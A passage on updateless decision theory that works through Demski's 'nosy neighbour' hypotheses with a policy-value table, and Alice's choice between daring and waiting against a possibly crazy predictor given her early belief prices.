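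Now suppose that each hypothesis also assigns value to what the AI would have made in the other world. Demski calls such hypotheses nosy neighbours. If rainbows are what matters, a policy of always making them is worth 200, because the rainbows in both worlds count.

| Policy | Each hypothesis values only its own world | Nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
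| Make whichever turns out to be valuable | 95 | 95 |

With nosy neighbour hypotheses, the AI makes rainbows whatever it finds out. When cousin_it asked how such a hypothesis could make sense, Demski said it might not, but that a broad prior contains a lot of nonsense that is hard to rule out without learning.

The envelope case also assumes that the agent has thought of both possibilities, and Alice hadn't. Suppose instead that her early belief state includes the crazy predictor, at a price of 5 cents. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a long computation will raise the price to 50 cents, and that otherwise the price will drop to zero. If she always dares, her expected payoff is −10 × 0.05, or −0.5. If she waits for the result and gives way to a daring predictor only when the price has risen, she gets −1 in the 10 per cent case and 0 otherwise, because a normal predictor swerves.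 Waiting therefore has an expected payoff of −0.1, so she waits, and she never needs to revise her prior.

She chooses differently if the early belief state gives the crazy predictor a price of zero but still gives a 10 per cent chance that this price will later rise to 50 cents. (This conflicts with No Expected Net Update, but that theorem doesn't constrain any single day.) By her early prices, the predictor is certainly normal and will take advantage of her if the price goes up. Waiting is still worth −0.1, but always daring is now worth 0. So she commits in advance to always daring, and ignores the computation that would have made her take the crazy predictor seriously.
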